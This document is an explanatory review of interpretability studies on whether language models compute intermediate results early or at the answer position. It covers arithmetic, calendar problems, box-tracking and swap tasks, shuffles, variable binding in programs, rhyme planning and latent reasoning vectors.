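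In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) studied a different kind of arithmetic, with prompts such as "Four months from October is". They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on all 144 combinations of month and interval, and took the highest-scoring month as the model's answer.

They compared two edits, each of which shifts a vector by the difference between two averages. The first edit changes an input. For example, shifting the vector above "October" towards the average for "March" should change the answer from February to July. The second edit changes the output directly, by shifting the vector in the last column from the average for prompts answered "February" to the average for prompts answered "July". For each edit, they measured how far the logit difference moved towards the new answer.

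Input edits had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and output edits in the last third. The same pattern appeared when the interval was edited instead of the month, and in tasks that used days of the week or hours on a clock. The layer where output edits began to have the larger effect differed between tasks by at most 2.5% of a model's depth, which is less than one layer in a 32-layer model.

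The crossing is good evidence that the models stop depending on the input columns at a similar depth in all three tasks. It doesn't show the order in which they compute intermediate results, because the two edits differ in both the column and the value they change. The experiment doesn't include an edit to the starting month in the last column. If that edit worked for a few layers before the output edit began to work, it would show that the last column first receives the month and then computes the answer from it.

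The crossing also happens later than the transfer in ordinary sums. It comes about two-thirds of the way up Llama 3.1 8B, around layer 21, while Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted version of the same model needed no information from other columns after layer 16. Edits above "October" still work between these two layers, so attention must still be moving information about the month after layer 16. Calendar problems may need a longer transfer. The intact model may also continue the transfer for longer than it needs to, since the restricted model shows only how little transfer is enough.

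### Which disagreements remain?

The experiments by Mamidanna and colleagues are mainly about position. They show that Llama 3 8B doesn't need to compute 42 + 20 in an earlier column, but the model could still add the three numbers in sequence across layers once they are in the last column, which is where Opus 4.5 goes through 21, 42 and 49 in order. The results are therefore compatible with the studies of two-fact questions, in which a model finds one result in lower layers and uses it in higher ones, although Mamidanna and colleagues describe them as contradicting those studies.

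This also helps explain why Csordás and colleagues found that all the tokens of a calculation mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to be evidence against step-by-step arithmetic. If the last column collects all the numbers at about the same depth, all their tokens would matter until then, even if the column goes on to use the numbers one after another.

Another apparent conflict concerns the early layers. Mamidanna and colleagues found that a model can go 15 layers without combining the numbers in a problem, but when Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues set the output of the first attention layer to zero in Llama 3.2 3B, 95.7% of the answers became wrong. Zeroing attention also removes general information about the task, which Mamidanna and colleagues preserved by averaging. When they instead let each token position attend only to itself and the start token in the early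 layers, the model got nothing right. Early attention seems to be necessary for recognising the kind of problem, but not for combining its numbers.

Arithmetic still differs from factual questions. Llama models seem to compute "Lennon" in the column above "Imagine", before it is used in the last column, but Llama 3 8B apparently doesn't compute 62 in the column above "20". Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that training to predict the next token leaves each column little capacity for results that only later tokens need. This can't be the whole explanation, because "Lennon" is also such a result, and training also adjusts earlier columns according to how well they support later predictions. A simpler explanation may be that adding early is often wasted computation. If "42 + 20" continues with "* 15", the model has to multiply 20 by 15 first.

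Brackets remove that risk, because nothing after "(4 + 17)" can change the sum inside. Claude could compute 21 before the last column and copy it there later. The published results don't show whether it does, and no one seems to have run the waiting experiment on bracketed expressions. No one has shown whether Llama 3 8B computes A + B as a step in computing A + B + C, either. Researchers could test this by replacing the value of A + B in the last column after layer 17 and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

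The form of the problem matters too. The restricted Llama 3 8B kept all of the right answers to prompts such as "The sum of 42 and 20 is", but only 0.5% of them when the same addition was a story about John's and Jane's cookies, and 0.1% when it was a short Python program. The program assigns the numbers to variables a and b, and the model has to print a + b. The model may need to copy the value of a into the column above the second "a" before the last column can use it, and the restrictions prevent that kind of transfer.

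## Do models update a result as they read, or work it out when asked?

A model that reads "Put the watch into Box 1" could work out the box's new contents immediately, in the columns above that sentence, or only later, when it has to answer a question about them. In mental arithmetic, Llama 3 8B can leave combining the numbers until the last column. The same question arises with stories, instructions and programs, which are longer and contain facts that keep changing.

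### Seven boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used prompts that list the contents of seven boxes and then give instructions to put, remove or move objects. A shortened example is "The coin is in Box 0, the lemon is in Box 1. Put the brush into Box 1. Remove the lemon from Box 1. Box 1 contains the", which the model should complete with "brush". They compared four hypotheses, two about positions and two about layers:

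- H1: the model updates the contents of all the boxes as it reads.
- H2: the model collects information about one box, once the question names it.
- H3: at the last token, the model applies the relevant instructions one after another in successive layers.
- H4: at the last token, the model combines the relevant instructions in parallel.

To test H1, the researchers trained 100 probes on the residual stream at the final "the", one for each possible object. Each probe predicted which box held its object, or that no box did. To test H2, they trained another 100 probes to predict only whether the object was in the box named in the question. Most objects are missing from any given prompt, so guessing "not present" is usually right. The researchers therefore also scored the probes on only the objects the prompt mentioned. In CodeLlama-13B, a 40-layer model that Meta trained further on code, the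 H1 probes' accuracy on mentioned objects stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The H2 probes reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5.

To test H3, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the same token to read what the queried box had held before each instruction that changed it. If the model applied the instructions in order, older contents should be readable in earlier layers than newer ones. But probe accuracy for older contents didn't peak in earlier layers. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results, and they concluded that H2 and H4 are right.

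Under H1, a model could keep an up-to-date record of each box in the column where the text last mentions it, so the final token would only have to fetch one record. Tang and colleagues looked for such records with probes above the box numbers in the instructions. When these probes predicted that an object was in the box, they were right only 13% of the time, compared with 57% at the final "the". But the probes covered only the last layer, whose output later columns can't read, so the low score is weaker evidence against H1 than it seems.

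The models were also bad at the task in this format. Without solved examples in the prompt, CodeLlama-13B gave the complete contents of a box at most 23% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B at most 56%. Two solved examples raised Llama's accuracy to 91% when one instruction affected the box, but the probing experiments didn't include solved examples. The test of H3 used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, but a model that tracked the boxes reliably might use a different method.

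### Putting and removing

Tang and colleagues used path patching to trace how CodeLlama-13B finds an object that an instruction has put into a box. Heads in early layers link the object to the box number within the instruction. When the question repeats that number, heads in the middle layers attend to the earlier mention and retrieve the object's position in the prompt. The last column receives this position, and heads in later layers use it to find the object and copy its name.

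The researchers confirmed that the middle layers carry an object's place in the list by using a patch that could produce a third answer. In the target prompt, the queried box held an apple, the first object listed, and another box held the second object, a piece of jade. In the source prompt, the queried box held an orange, the second object listed. Copying the source prompt's middle-layer activations at the final "the" into the target prompt could make the model answer "jade", which is wrong for both prompts. The patch had transferred "second in the list" but not the orange. In layers 30 to 40, the activations at the same token carry the object itself. So at the last token the model first finds the place and then the object, but these steps don't follow the order of the instructions.

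Removal works differently. Adding an instruction to remove an object raised the logits of most objects in the prompt but raised the removed object's logit much less, so that object fell in the ranking. This happened to a lesser degree even when the question was about a different box. Probes could detect that an object had been removed both at the object's name and at the box number in the instruction. Erasing this information at the object's name, in early layers, made the model name the object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model therefore seems to use a marker of the object's removal without using the information about which box it left.

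This account predicts mistakes that the original test questions couldn't reveal, because in those questions no two boxes held the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three new situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
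| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the prompt removes one pill and asks about the other box | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes a peach, puts it into a different box and asks about that box | 62% | 1% |

The pill examples are the best evidence, because the instruction about the hat makes no sense as written and a person might assume that the writer had confused the box numbers. The account is incomplete for Llama, which almost always handled the peach's removal and return correctly. Erasing the mark at the most effective layer brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures with hats and pills, but in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures with peaches, perhaps because the model also has to get the order of the two peach instructions right.

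So CodeLlama computes part of the result as it reads. Within the first several layers, it marks an object as removed in the column above the object's name. But the researchers found these marks only within the instruction that removes the object, and they saw no sign that the model combines them from one instruction to the next.

### Swapped boxes

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies a simpler task that most of the tested models solve almost perfectly. Boxes R, S and T contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy. The prompt describes swapping the contents of R and S, then ends with a question about what R contains.

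Patches in Gemma 2 9B showed that, in the later layers, the object's identity went directly from the column where the text first mentions the sock to the last column. Only information about which boxes were involved passed through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had updated its record at the swap, it should have moved "sock" into a column of the swap sentence and read the answer from there. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model leaves the original pairs unchanged and uses the swap to change which pair it looks up. If the pairs are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the swap turns a request for pair 0 into a request for pair 1, which contains the sock.

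They tested this by changing which positions a group of attention heads attends to. They took the heads' attention weights from a prompt in which the answer was in the first pair and copied them into the original run. The logit of "rabbit", the object in the first pair of the original prompt, rose by 6.79. In a control, the source prompt had different objects but the answer was in the same place as before. Copying the weights then raised the logit of the source's object by only 0.26. These heads therefore mostly control where the model attends and don't carry the object.

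Another of their arguments is weaker. They found that patching at the full stop after the swap sentence affected the answer less than patching at the last token, but a patch at the last token is bound to succeed in high enough layers. The full stop may also be the wrong place to look for an updated record.

The results held with more boxes and with an extra swap that didn't affect the answer. The experiments don't show what happens when several swaps affect the same box. Working everything out at the end would be hardest in that case, because the model would have to follow a chain of swaps in the layers left after the question.

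### Who is doing the tracking?

A decoder can also keep track of the facts itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows this using short stories in which people carry objects between rooms. If Mary picks up a football and walks into the garden, the football is in the garden too, though this is never stated. Liu saved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's layer-14 activations at the end of each sentence and tried to read every object's location from them.

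A linear probe got 42% of the locations right. Liu then built a decoder that reads where each person is and who holds each object, and works out the objects' locations by a fixed rule. It got 46.2% right when it made a separate prediction for each sentence. It got 98.1% right when it carried people's locations and the objects' holders forward from one sentence to the next, and 97.3% when it did so using only the sentences read so far.

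The activations were the same in all these tests. They evidently contain a good record of what each sentence changes, and the decoder does most of the adding up. The 98% is therefore poor evidence that Qwen maintains an updated picture of the story. It isn't evidence against this either, because these figures come from one layer and one token per sentence.

### Models trained to keep track

Small models can learn to combine changes as they read. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After every shuffle, the model had to give the current order.

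One way to do this is to apply one shuffle per layer, which would take about 100 layers. A much shorter way uses the fact that shuffles can be grouped, so that a₀a₁a₂a₃ equals (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). Each layer can then double the number of shuffles that a column combines:

```
x(t, l) holds  a(t − 2^l + 1) · … · a(t)
```

After one layer, a column has combined the last two shuffles; after two layers, the last four; and after seven layers, up to 128. Li and colleagues found signs of this pattern in models with different architectures and sizes. They changed the first shuffle, then restored the original activations from the start of the text up to a chosen position. The stretch they had to restore to recover the right answer grew roughly exponentially with depth. The accuracy of probes for the current order grew similarly.

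As a shortcut, some models also worked out early on whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then gradually narrowed down the rest. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Li and colleagues caution that their proposed methods would produce these patterns, but that finding the patterns doesn't prove the models use those methods.

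The intermediate results in this method are easy to miss. The product a₂a₃ describes how the order changes between two points, but not the order at either one. A probe for the order after two shuffles could therefore fail in the last column even if the model was combining shuffles in sequence.

Tang and colleagues suspect that these models differ from the ones in the box experiments because the box instructions name the objects, so a model can retrieve an object without tracking every change. The training also differs. Li and colleagues' models had to produce the current order at every position, so every column needed a result, whereas a pretrained model reading about boxes doesn't need one until the question comes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) notes that the shuffling results show what transformers can learn, but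 not whether models use the same procedure to understand ordinary language.

### Following variables through a program

A transformer trained on short programs shows that a model may compute a value before it reads the question, even when it has to answer only once. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer model on programs with 16 assignments and a final query. A program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q among irrelevant assignments, and end with a query for z. After training, the model answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

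Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another number and patched the resulting activations into the original run. Where the number took the longer route, it moved line by line, mostly in layers 6 to 9, to the "b" in q = b and then to the "q" in z = q, and it reached the query in layer 10. They also found a small set of directions that carries the number, and swapping only those directions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time.

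The columns above these assignments come before the query, so the model must compute the same values there whether or not the answer depends on them. Wu and colleagues say that the model tracks only the information it needs to follow the assignments and doesn't maintain the program's complete state. This could mean that each line's column holds the value of its own variable and no single column holds them all, but it can't mean that the model follows only the chain that leads to the answer.

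The model also kept a shortcut from earlier in training. When the answer was on the first line, the number often went straight to the last column in the lowest layers. In programs with four assignments to follow, patching traced the number only as far as the second, although the model still answered correctly. The line-by-line account is therefore best supported for shorter chains.

### Rhymes chosen before the end of the line

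A model can also select a word before it has to write it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped the lens's "fight" direction with its "light" direction, the line ended in "morning light" instead.

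The change from "coming" to "morning" matters more than the new rhyme because it shows that the model was already using the planned word to select an earlier one. But this is only one couplet, and because the researchers applied the swap at every position, the result doesn't show whether the model computed the rhyme at the line break or just before "coming".

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested the line break directly in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, linear probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at the first word of the next line. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, patches at the last word of the first line stopped working around layer 30, just as patches at the line break began to work. At layer 33, patching the line break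 produced the other couplet's rhyme 63% of the time. This estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, with success rates between 40% and 90%.

In every other model, including Llama 3.1 70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, while patching the last word of the first line stayed effective. The rhyme was readable at the line break, but the models still took it from the earlier word, much as Gemma 2 takes the sock from its first mention.

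*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also found that, across 8,640 lines, interventions at the line break didn't change the rhyme, although the same directions did change it when applied close to the rhyme word. The paper concludes that the tested models choose the rhyme when they write it, but allows that a plan could exist in a form these interventions miss.

Other evidence suggests that some open models do prepare for the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered features related to rhyme and measured how soon the new line departed from the original. Steering changed the words before the rhyme more than ordinary random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes testing whether the model can restore a line's missing last word without seeing the first line. If it can, the earlier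 words were already leading up to the rhyme.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A model could have no usable plan at the line break and still form one a few words before the end. The studies also used different models, so the swap in Claude may not reveal much about smaller ones.

### Reasoning in vectors between question and answer

Some models get extra positions to work in after reading the question. Instead of writing out their reasoning, they produce a series of vectors and feed each one back in at the first layer. This lets later steps use all the layers again, as writing down "21" does, but it produces no text for a person to read.

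Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such method, CODI. A "teacher" mode of the model learns to write out every step. A "student" mode produces six vectors and then the answer, and training pushes its activations just before the answer towards the teacher's. The task was to apply this rule to a list of numbers:

```
s₁ = x₁
sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1,   keeping the remainder after division by 50
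```

For the inputs 4, 6 and 3, the intermediate result s₂ is 4 × 6 + 1 = 25. The next step gives 25 × 3 + 1 = 76, so the answer is 26, the remainder after dividing by 50.

In this two-step version, Liang and Pan could read s₂ at all six vectors with the logit lens. To test whether the model used it, they changed the second input and patched in activations from the original run. Patches at the marker before the vectors could restore every answer. Patches at the first and second vectors restored up to about 80% and 70% of answers, and patches at the last four restored none.

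The later vectors may still matter. When the researchers stopped the answer position from reading the markers and all six vectors, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Leaving any one of the first four vectors readable recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the third and fourth vectors hold usable copies of s₂. Patching either of them alone probably fails because the other vectors still hold the wrong value, while a patch near the start can spread to the rest.

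The model handled the last input separately, reading it directly from the prompt at the answer position and combining it with s₂. This input wasn't readable in the vectors, and patching it there had no effect.

With three steps, both intermediate results, s₂ and s₃, were readable in the vectors. With four or more, the lens and probes reliably found only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two. Patching still showed that earlier inputs affected the answer through the vectors, though later inputs generally had more influence. But the researchers didn't find a full chain of intermediate results, even when they gave the model up to 20 vectors for 31 steps.

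Liang and Pan attribute this partly to the arithmetic. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about the previous value is lost. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers preserve all of it, and the chance that three in a row do so is about 7%. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs. When the rule divides by a prime such as 41, every multiplier preserves all the information. In that case the model performed much worse on long lists, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

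*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) compares two ways of organizing such a computation, using two transformers that run the same three layers repeatedly. Each received a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, and learned only from the final answers.

The first transformer kept the current entity at the answer position, and each loop applied the next relation to it. When the researchers replaced the vector there with one from another list, the model usually applied the original list's next relation to the other list's entity. In the second transformer, each entity appeared at the position of the relation that led to it, so the result moved along the list. Replacing the vector at the fifth relation changed the final answer as predicted in 73% of 14-step lists.

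The first transformer works out the result at the end, and the second updates it as it reads. Transformers can therefore learn either procedure for the same task. These two differ in several details of design and training, so the comparison doesn't show why they learned different procedures. On some tasks, both also gave correct answers for lists longer than those they had trained on, even though they didn't consistently represent every intermediate result.
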